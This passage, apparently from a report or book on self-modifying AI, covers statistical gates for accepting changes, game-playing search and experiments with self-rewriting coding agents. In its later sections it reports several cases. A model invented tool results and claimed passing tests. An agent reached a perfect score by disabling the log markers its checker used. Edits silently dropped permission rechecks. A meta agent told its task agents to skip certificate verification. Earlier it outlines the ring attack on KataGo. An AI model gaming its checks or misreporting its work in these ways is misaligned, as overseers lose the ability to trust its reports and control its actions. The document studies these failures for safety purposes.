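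Another version of the rule treats each comparison as a bet. The gate starts with 1 unit and bets a fifth of its current holding on the new version each time, so a win multiplies the holding by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the new version is no better than the old, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Testers can therefore stop and accept the new version as soon as the holding reaches 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is no better.

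To control the risk over a whole series of attempts, the gate divides a total budget, say 5%, among them. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, attempt k gets 5%/[k(k + 1)]. These shares never add up to more than 5%, even if the series never ends. The last column below is for a real improvement that wins 55% of comparisons, when the gate may make at most 512 comparisons.

| Attempt | Allowed error | Units needed | Chance of accepting the improvement |
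|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 23.6% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 15.1% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 4.6% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 32,800 | 1.0% |

The gate avoids the 63% risk of the earlier example, but it gradually stops accepting anything. A better test would help only a little, since even the best possible one with 512 comparisons would accept this improvement 14.6% of the time at the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence per attempt has a fixed limit of this kind, the gate will almost certainly accept only a finite number of changes, which is similar to what happened with the chain of ever weaker proof systems.

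The number of comparisons needed, though, grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Under the simpler rule, a gain of 0.1 requires 738 comparisons at the first attempt and about 3,400 at the thousandth. Developers who can run the extra tests can keep the total risk of a false acceptance at 5% and still make progress.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that estimates integrals, where proposals changed how finely it divided up the calculation. When the program adopted any change that looked better in a quick first test, 76.5% of runs included a harmful change. When changes also had to pass the gate, no run did, but the program needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. With no errors in 2,000 runs, the error rate could still be about 0.19%. An alternative confirmation policy also produced no errors, so the experiment is stronger evidence for testing changes a second time than for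 this particular budget.

The budget's effect is clearer in a simulation where the true gain from each change is known. Over 40 rounds, a gate that tested every change at the 5% level accepted at least one worthless change in about 4% of runs, compared with 0.15% for the gate with a shared budget. Most of those worthless changes were harmless. The shared budget also reduced the number of real improvements accepted per run, from 5.4 to 5.0 when the largest possible gains were 0.25, and from 1.3 to 0.3 when they were 0.10, which meant giving up most of the available progress.

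The evidence from machine learning is thinner. In the first version of the paper, the gate accepted no changes on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. One change looked 2.9 percentage points better in a quick first test but about 4 points worse in a longer one. The same version reported certified gains on two other image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on a simulated moon landing, but a later revision no longer counts them as certified. For CIFAR-10, the average gain over 25 training runs was 2.35 percentage points, and the first version gave a lower bound just above zero. In the revision, one such bound is −79.66 points. The new setting may well be better, since the bound has to allow for rare and enormous losses that 25 runs can't exclude. Still, it is risky to rely on a certificate without checking how the gate calculated it.

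The first version also let the gate carry its winnings over from one proposal to the next, so evidence for a good change could help a later bad one pass. In the revised simulations, the gate starts every attempt with 1 unit.

Even a correct certificate covers only the average score on the chosen test. Suppose a new planner for the parcel program raises deliveries every day but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of sending a lorry over a weak bridge. In 3,400 simulated days, testers would have about a 29% chance of seeing such an accident, and one accident would hardly change the average. They would need a separate test for accidents, with far more trials.

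*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) offers a related guarantee that every change accepted by the gate with a capacity cap, described earlier, lowers the true error rate and not just the measured one. Guarantees of this kind require test cases that the agent has not influenced. Wu and colleagues keep the verifier outside the part of the system that may change, and the proposer must settle on a candidate before the gate draws the test cases. If the proposer sees the cases first, it can choose a candidate that happens to do well on them.

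A system that rewrites itself freely will tend to break these conditions. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that such an agent may produce its own data, its own evaluator and the set of candidate changes. Sengupta's design therefore freezes the underlying model and allows changes only to a small component that steers it and to the software around it, with a fixed error budget for the whole series of changes. This restriction makes the certificates easier to trust, but a much more capable successor would probably require changes to the model itself, which the design rules out.

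## Self-modification compared with game-playing search

Developers of game-playing programs regularly replace one program with a stronger one whose play they can't predict, and their methods work well. Some programs have improved from random moves to superhuman play within days through many such replacements. Like an agent considering a change to itself, a game program has to choose before it can work out all the consequences. But the developers' methods rely on features of games that few other decisions share.

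### How a program chooses a move

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of positions. The current position is the root, and each legal move leads from one position to another. If the program could follow every line to the end of the game, it could work backwards from the results and play perfectly. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish, a champion chess program, examined 70 million positions a second. At that speed, examining 10⁴⁷ positions would take more than 10³¹ years.

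The program therefore cuts the tree off after some number of moves and estimates how good each final position, or leaf, is. In this example, 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss:

| Program's move | Estimate after one reply | Estimate after the other reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so the program plays B. Alpha-beta search saves work by skipping branches that can't affect the choice. Once the program has calculated that B is worth 0.5 and that one reply to A leaves it with 0.4, it can ignore all other replies to A. Stockfish and Deep Blue both searched roughly this way. They estimated leaf values from features people chose, such as pawn structure and king safety, with carefully tuned weights.

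AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the company DeepMind, used Monte Carlo tree search instead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how a neural network gives each position an estimated chance of winning and gives each move a prior probability. The program runs many simulations, each of which follows a path down the tree to a new leaf. At every position on the way, it tries the move with the highest value of

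Q + c × P/(1 + N).

Here Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations of the move, P is the network's prior probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c controls how much the search explores. With c = 4, move A scores 0.8 if it has Q = 0.6, P = 0.5 and N = 9. Move B scores 0.9 if it has Q = 0.5, P = 0.2 and N = 1, so the program tries B next. If that leads to a leaf worth 0.3, B's average drops to 0.4 and its score to about 0.67, so the program goes back to A. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program favours the moves it has tried most often.

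Earlier programs of this type estimated a leaf's value by playing many quick, partly random games from that position to the end. If a program won 620 of 1,000 games, its estimate was 0.62. AlphaGo Zero used its network's estimate instead.

Dice and hidden cards add uncertainty about the world. A backgammon program averages over the possible rolls. If a position will be worth 0.9 after a six and 0.3 after any other number, its value before the roll is 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.4. A card-playing program can deal the unseen cards in many ways and average the results, although this method alone gives bluffing no value.

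Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so with best play on both sides, every position is a win, a draw or a loss. An estimate of 0.5 only means the program hasn't had time to work out which. This is logical uncertainty, like the parcel program's uncertainty about faults in its new planner. Game programs routinely deal with it, which gives some support to Christiano's view that an agent can treat self-modification as an ordinary estimate.

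A chess program's uncertainty is about positions, not about its own future reasoning. When it looks ten moves ahead, it fills in its own later moves using its current search and leaf estimates. An agent that rewrites itself can't predict its later choices this way, because a different reasoner will make them.

### Trusting a player without predicting its moves

The programmers of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could trust it without predicting its moves because they knew it searched for moves that led towards winning positions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of a program's actions and more sure of their outcome.

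Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect very different games. If your lists give 90% to sound moves, RandomBlue has only about a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 moves without a mistake. You don't expect Deep Blue to make mistakes at that rate. The other 10% went to moves that look bad to you, and if Deep Blue plays one, you have probably misjudged the move.

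If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, you should therefore expect to do worse than you thought, but if RandomBlue makes it, you should expect to win sooner. An overseer can reason the same way about a surprising proposal from a very capable system. The proposal probably serves the system's goal better than anything the overseer had considered, which is good news only if the overseer shares that goal. A surprising move from Deep Blue would have been good news for the IBM team, who wanted it to win, but not for Kasparov.

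In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky remarked that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov with nothing like Kasparov's reasoning. Steinhardt replied that people were still quite confident it wouldn't build an army of tiny robots. Yudkowsky attributed this confidence to Deep Blue's limits, since it modelled only the chessboard and wasn't powerful enough to reason about anything else. Amodei doubted that Deep Blue was so hard to understand. If it used something like alpha-beta search, a person could read from the search tree which move it ranked highest, which replies it predicted and how it would answer them. Yudkowsky agreed to some extent.

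An observer learns less from reading AlphaGo Zero's search tree, because the leaf estimates come from a neural network. Silver and colleagues tested the network without search by having it play the move to which it assigned the highest probability. It had an Elo rating of 3,055, just below the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The search added a great deal, but the network alone had a lot of skill that an observer could not explain by summarizing the tree.

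The chess player in Yudkowsky's example, which decides to think for another minute, can estimate how much that minute will improve its expected result. Suppose its best move so far is worth 0.60 and another is worth 0.55. It expects that a minute's thought has a 20% chance of raising the second estimate to 0.75 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.50. The player will switch moves only in the first case, so thinking raises its expected result from 0.60 to 0.63. If having one less minute later in the game would lower its expected result by less than 0.03, it should keep thinking.

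There is good reason to trust a chess program's move more after a longer search, because the extra time doesn't change the program's goal and developers can measure the benefit. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Self-modification may change a system's goal as well as how much it thinks, so trusting the result requires stronger justification.

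### Decisions with missing branches

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) extends the chess program's method to decisions in general. An agent that can't analyse a whole decision tree cuts off some branches and gives each cut end a number, which estimates the expected utility it would have found by analysing the missing part. The agent then works backwards, averaging the values where chance decides and taking the highest where it will choose. It uses its own probabilities when the odds aren't known, as they are for a roulette wheel.

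A tree may also lack branches that the agent never thought of. Hammond calls a tree "enlivened" when such a branch is added, and his main example is Homer's story of the Sirens. Sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a long one around it. They didn't know that anyone who heard the Sirens sing would stay on the island and die. A sorceress had warned Odysseus, so he told his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begged for release.

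The story of Odysseus and the Sirens resembles self-modification because the song changes what the listener wants. The crew couldn't hear the song and couldn't have argued with Odysseus about it. They protected him by following the instructions he had given before he changed, and he couldn't untie himself. An overseer far less capable than a changed system could likewise follow the instructions the system gave before the change, as long as the system can't remove its restraints.

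If there is a probability η that something unforeseen happens after a choice, Hammond values the choice at

(1 − η) × value of the foreseen branch + η × estimate for the unforeseen branch.

Suppose the parcel program rates its old planner at 0.8. It rates the new one at 0.9 if nothing unforeseen happens and 0.2 otherwise. If η, the probability of something unforeseen, is 10%, the new planner is worth 0.83 and the program should switch. If η is 20%, the new planner is worth 0.76 and the program should keep the old one. The break-even value is about 14%, but no one has a record that would show whether η is 10% or 20%. Hammond argues that an agent can use such estimates consistently, as it would ordinary utilities and probabilities, but he accepts that consistency alone doesn't justify the estimates.

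The unforeseen branch might also involve a change of values. Hammond discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, which teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and changes their basic preferences. Paul argues that standard decision models fail here because people can't know beforehand what the outcomes will be worth to them. Hammond responds by treating the decision as one whose tree may be enlivened. But his method extends the agent's present utility function to new outcomes without changing its scores for the old ones. It therefore suits a successor with new options better than one with new values, which would score even the old outcomes differently.

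Hammond also describes how a strong player can overlook something simple. In 2006 the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, made a move that let the program Deep Fritz checkmate him immediately. He had been planning the move for five turns and said afterwards that he had rechecked the line many times. Hammond attributes the mistake to Kramnik's failure to update his mental model of the game, so that each check repeated the same oversight. Many much weaker players would have seen the checkmate at once. An agent that rechecks its own proposal could make this kind of mistake, and a weaker overseer might catch it if the fault is as easy to recognise as a checkmate.

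### AlphaGo Zero's gate

AlphaGo Zero's training is the closest that game-playing comes to self-modification. The program played against itself, using search to choose each move. Because search usually found better moves than the network alone, the developers trained the network to predict the results of the search. The improved network then made the next round of searches stronger. Silver and colleagues trained it to reduce

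(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

In the first term, v is the network's forecast of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network forecasts 0.6, the squared error is 0.16 when the player wins and 2.56 when the player loses, so bad estimates of positions lead to large corrections. The second term rewards the network for giving moves probabilities p that are close to the search's probabilities π. The last term discourages large parameters θ. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

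The new network didn't automatically replace the old one. In their account of AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues describe a gate that AlphaGo Zero used after each round of training. The new player faced the best player so far and took its place if it won by a margin of 55%. Each match had 400 games, so a challenger that had to win more than 55% needed at least 221 wins. If the games are independent, its chance of passing depends on its true strength as follows:

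| True chance of winning each game | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The gate rarely accepts a weaker player, but it also rejects most small improvements. Those rejections do little harm because training continues and small gains can accumulate until a later challenger passes. Accepting an equally strong challenger does no harm, so the 2% error rate matters less than a similar rate would for changes that might be dangerous.

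Comparing each new player only with the last one can also miss lost skills. *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, a news report on AlphaGo Zero, quotes lead researcher David Silver as saying that programs often learn to beat their predecessor but forget how to beat earlier versions. Suppose B beats A in 60% of games, C beats B in 60% and A beats C in 60%. A gate that compares only the latest two versions would probably accept B, then C, then A again, so three apparent improvements would return the program to where it started. To check for this, developers have to keep the old versions and test new ones against them. AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem, and its rating rose smoothly throughout training.

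AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, had no such gate. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version for self-play. In Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. An equally strong player would do at least that well about 3% of the time. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as slightly stronger.

The match didn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the programs differed in other ways. For instance, AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board and AlphaZero didn't. AlphaZero also didn't play the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days. Still, AlphaZero's success shows that a self-play program can improve without a gate. This is probably because an update that makes the player worse soon affects its results, and further training corrects it. Developers can't rely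 on this correction if a change does damage that never appears in the score.

### Where the comparison fails

AlphaGo Zero's gate could compare two networks by the results of their games, without relying on either network's evaluation of the other, because the rules of Go determine who has won. A beginner can count the points on a finished board without understanding the moves that led there. A weak overseer can therefore judge a much stronger player, whereas most self-modifications by a stronger system are difficult for a weak overseer to judge.

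Silver and colleagues also trained a network on the games of human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. An overseer who chose the system that agreed more closely with human experts would have picked the weaker player. In Go, the score would have exposed the mistake, but an overseer judging whether a new system gives better advice on government policy, for example, may have only expert opinion to rely on.

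A move in a game changes the board but not the player's way of evaluating it, whereas a self-modification can change the evaluator too. Consider an agent that rates its future at 0.7 if it stays as it is and 0.6 if it makes a certain change. The changed agent would rate that same future at 0.9. The higher rating might come from better judgement, or it might come from a new goal:

| Effect of the change | Probability | Value by the old goal | Rating by the new evaluator |
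|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgement, same goal | 4/7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Different goal | 3/7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The agent rates the change at 0.9 × 4/7 + 0.2 × 3/7 = 0.6, its average value by the old goal. Learning that the new evaluator gives 0.9 shouldn't alter this rating, because it would give 0.9 whether or not the goal had changed. The agent should refuse the change unless it finds other evidence that raises the probability of an unchanged goal above 5/7, or about 71%. A hedonistic agent would go by the new evaluator's 0.9 and accept the change.

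If two game programs gave a position such different values, developers could play ten games from it between equally strong players. Eight wins would be more than 2,000 times as likely if the position were worth 0.9 as if it were worth 0.2. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator also changed in every round of training, but the new and old evaluators could both be judged by the same count of wins. An agent's goals can't be checked against such a count, and experience doesn't correct errors in them.

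Developers can also replay games as often as they like. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, and a loss uses up only computing time. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in its 40-day training run. The parcel program can test a new planner on records of past days, but those records won't show how drivers and customers would have reacted to different routes. Developers get no second attempt at some changes, such as giving the successor control of its own backups.

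Finally, a game has a known list of possible outcomes. A chess program may misjudge whether a position leads to a win, a draw or a loss, but no other result is possible, so it doesn't need Hammond's η for the unforeseen. A more capable successor may have options that nobody listed when it was built, possibly outside the area its designers had in mind.

Some self-modifications share these features of games. A developer can compare two sorting routines on millions of lists, and anyone can check whether a list is in order. The comparison with games is a good guide for changes like this, but a poor one for changes to an agent's goals or to the methods it will use to judge later changes.

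### Defeats by unusual play

Even in Go, a program's match results have been a misleading guide to its reliability. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaZero's. Their best attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, which won by leading KataGo into serious mistakes rather than by playing well.

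In the best-known attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. People can learn this method, and in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without a computer's help during play.

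Before the attack, a developer could have played a new version of KataGo against an old one for thousands of games without finding this weakness. If neither version tries to surround a ring, neither loses that way, and the match measures only how they perform in the situations they tend to create. Human expectations wouldn't have been a reliable guide to the gaps either, because a program can be far better than any person overall and still lack something that people consider basic. Silver and colleagues had already noticed that AlphaGo Zero came to understand "ladders" only late in its training, though human beginners learn this capturing sequence early.

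In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to protect Go programs. They trained programs on hand-built positions that illustrated the attack, trained them in repeated rounds against new attackers, and tried a different type of neural network. Some defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

These researchers knew what the weakness was, could replay games as often as their computers allowed and had a clear score. An overseer checking a self-modification usually has none of these advantages. The attackers did show that a weaker player can expose faults in a much stronger one by deliberately searching for them. Before deciding whether to accept a proposed successor, an overseer could likewise train other programs to make it fail. Finding no fault would give only limited reassurance, though, since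 each defended Go program looked safe until somebody trained a new attacker.

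## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

Since 2025, researchers have let programs edit their own source code over many generations and compared the versions by their scores on test problems. Each program is an agent built around a language model. The surrounding software, or scaffold, gives the model instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and determines how its answers are used. Most of these experiments change only the scaffold and leave the model as released.

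### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system began with one simple coding agent, which could run commands and could view or overwrite whole files. It then repeated four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
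2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at coding problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The test in the last step is very lenient. An agent that does worse than its parent still enters the archive, and its score affects only how often the system later picks it as a parent. No person approves the individual changes. The agents can't alter the language models, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

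After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks in Python, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the share of problems solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ordinary engineering, such as a tool that replaced a particular piece of text instead of the whole file. Other changes made the agent attempt a problem several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

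The loose gate helped because the best agent's ancestors on SWE-bench Verified include two versions that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A gate like AlphaGo Zero's, which accepted only clear winners, would have rejected both and lost everything built on them. When the researchers removed the archive and always continued from the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. When they had the first agent write all the changes, progress soon slowed, so the later agents were better at modifying agents. A loose gate does little harm in a laboratory, where a bad version only wastes some test runs, but anyone deciding whether to put one of these agents to work would need a stricter one.

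The system picked its winner partly by its score on the same tasks, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Polyglot was a fairer test because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified had not seen it before. That agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot's tasks, about twice the first agent's share. The evolved agent also kept its advantage with a different model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

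SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. These defects distort an agent's absolute score more than they distort a comparison between two agents that share a model and face the same tests. They are a bigger problem when a loop selects for the score over many generations, because the loop can favour changes that happen to suit a faulty test.

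### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to correct a different fault. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its supposed result, including a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this and averaged the scores over three tasks. Their software put special markers in the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker treated this as an imitated tool call.

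In 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the output. Another agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers to the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker looked for imitations of those markers, so the model could go on inventing results without being detected.

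The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, which made such tampering less common, but the agent could still edit something the checker relied on. An overseer who looked only at the scores would have chosen the agent that had disabled the check. Zhang and colleagues caught the problem because they could read the change, a short piece of Python. This kind of review works less well as changes become longer and harder to follow, and the researchers warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to interpret.

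### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding problems will also write better modifications. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this on finished family trees by correlating the figure each system had used to judge an agent with the best score any of that agent's descendants reached. A correlation of 1 would mean that the figure predicted the descendants' success perfectly, and 0 that it didn't predict it at all.

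| System | Correlation, 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Correlation, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA, another self-improving coding agent | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

At a correlation of 0.285, differences in present score account for only about 8% of the variation in the descendants' success.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family, pooling the agent's test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose two agents have two offspring each:

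| Agent | Own tests passed | Tests passed by each offspring | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 70 of 180, or 39% |
| B | 24 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 90 of 180, or 50% |

A system that went by the agents' own scores would usually build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B. It adds some randomness to the choice so that families with few results are still sometimes chosen. It also decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task. Earlier systems ran each new agent through a whole batch of tests, even if it failed nine in a row. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the number of agents grows roughly as the number of tests to the power 0.6, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

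Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on all 500 tasks, the share solved rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of the tasks in a related collection that was not used in the run, compared with 34.8% for the agent it started from.

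The correlations slightly overstate the new method's advantage. To predict an agent's best descendant, it can use the results of the agent's other descendants, which the older systems ignore. The table also gives more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the new method's lead over SICA on SWE-bench Verified shrinks, with correlations of 0.512 for the new method and 0.444 for SICA.

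The weak correlations matter more to an overseer than the remedy does, because a new successor has no descendants. Its pooled result is simply its own score, which poorly predicts how its descendants will perform. The overseer could let the candidate produce several generations in isolation and judge those before accepting it, but this takes time and is safe only if the isolation holds.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of how well an agent's family would turn out could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that anyone can repeat a test under the same conditions, and that finding proofs uses no resources. These assumptions suit a laboratory search for a good coding agent. But a deployed system could do harm through an intermediate version, and under the first assumption that harm would not count.

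### Editing the procedure for making changes

An agent can get better at a task without getting better at modifying itself. If the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved agents to write poems, better poets wouldn't necessarily be better at editing code. People also wrote its procedure for turning test logs into a proposed change specifically for coding tasks, and the agents can't edit it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. The language models, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, as did the rule for picking parent agents, except in some preliminary experiments.

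On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. The researchers then had them predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot task, the agents practised on making the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

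| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement, because the first agent scored 0 for not giving its answers in the required format. One later version accepted 94% of the papers and still got 52% right, so much of the gain required no judgement of the papers. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system wasn't statistically significant on either task. Hyperagents therefore roughly matched the hand-adapted system without anyone having to rewrite the procedure for each new task.

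The best evidence that the meta agents had improved comes from a transfer test. Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from these runs to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and let each meta agent produce new task agents for 50 iterations without changing itself. The median improvement was 0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent's procedure for making changes.

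The evolved programs had acquired some sensible features. One was a table of every version's scores, used to calculate whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another was a file of notes for later versions. In one note, the program recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that it should combine the two. It later recorded that the next attempt had overcorrected and was accepting almost everything.

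The advantage faded once the meta agents could change again. After 200 iterations of full self-modification on the grading task, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, which would require each round of changes to make the next round more productive.

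### When a detected failure stays in use

The archives in these systems preserve old versions in case they prove useful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* that the archives can also keep a version in use after a test has shown it to be unsafe.

The programs in these experiments had to check permissions before acting, for example before opening a file or publishing something on a user's behalf. The first version of each program, called the founder, was correct. A language model then edited the program over several generations to make it run more efficiently or easier to maintain. The researchers wrote the rules about permitted actions and recorded what each program did. To count as correct, a program had to follow these rules and also complete permitted work, so a program that refused everything failed.

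One typical edit made the program save the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the version number on the user's access token changed. The edited program passed every test and made fewer checks. The researchers then changed the service so that a user's permission could depend on a grant held by someone else. Withdrawing that grant ended the permission without changing the token's version number, so the edited program kept acting without permission. The original program still behaved correctly because it checked every time.

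The researchers introduced a change of this kind after four generations in 72 series of edits. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail at permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. Even the strongest record on past tests did not protect against an untested condition.

The researchers then compared rules for rechecking old versions. A system has to choose which program to run now and which to edit next, and it can recheck either, both or neither under the new conditions.

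| Programs that the system rechecks | Unsafe programs in use at the end, of 72 | Fully correct programs, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 32 |
| Only the one it edits | 22 | 32 |
| Only the one it runs | 0 | 72 |
| Both | 0 | 72 |

Rechecking only the program to be edited made no difference to safety, because the unsafe program kept its old high score and the system went on running it.

The same thing happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for scoring, picking parents and updating the archive. In 22 of 48 series, the system still selected an unsafe program after 100 edits, even though its archive contained a correct one each time. When the researchers updated the stored scores, the system switched to a correct program, in one recorded case before the editor had written any new code. Tests with new combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in 3 of the 48 programs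 after 60 edits, so a recheck can miss faults that its tests don't cover.

A failure can also persist when the rules haven't changed and the stored scores are up to date. Many systems keep the current program if they reject every proposed replacement, which is sensible when the current program works. But in 14 of the comparisons, the current program and both proposals all failed the tests, and the system kept running a program it had just found to be unsafe. Restoring the founder solved the problem every time, as it was bound to, because the founder was correct and the rules hadn't changed. After a change in the rules, a system should test the founder too, and stop acting if nothing passes.

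Editors found repairs more often when they worked on the founder than when they worked on the failed code. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of editing the failed code, compared with one after six generations of editing the founder. An editor that starts from the failed code may carry over the assumption that caused the failure. The difference varied in size between language models, and one model repaired its programs from either starting point.

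These precautions didn't prevent improvement. In a longer study of 288 matched series, systems that ran the full set of tests from the start all ended with correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the tests. So did systems that returned to an earlier version when necessary, after checking that it still passed.

An overseer could apply these rules without understanding the edits, but would need a starting program known to be correct and tests that detect unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues supplied both. They also kept the editing model fixed, so they didn't study an editor that changes along with the program.

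### Bad habits that successors inherit

Researchers use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent adapts through its own experience. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite three studies of such changes, including Shuai Shao and colleagues' *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Together, the studies report agents that reuse insecure tools, memories that deteriorate and behaviour that drifts.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on hyperagents in which Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in a benchmark. The tasks involved servers that had signed their own security certificates. A program normally checks a server's certificate to confirm that it is connected to the right server, and a self-signed certificate fails that check. To pass the tasks, the meta agent added a permanent instruction for the task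 agent to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

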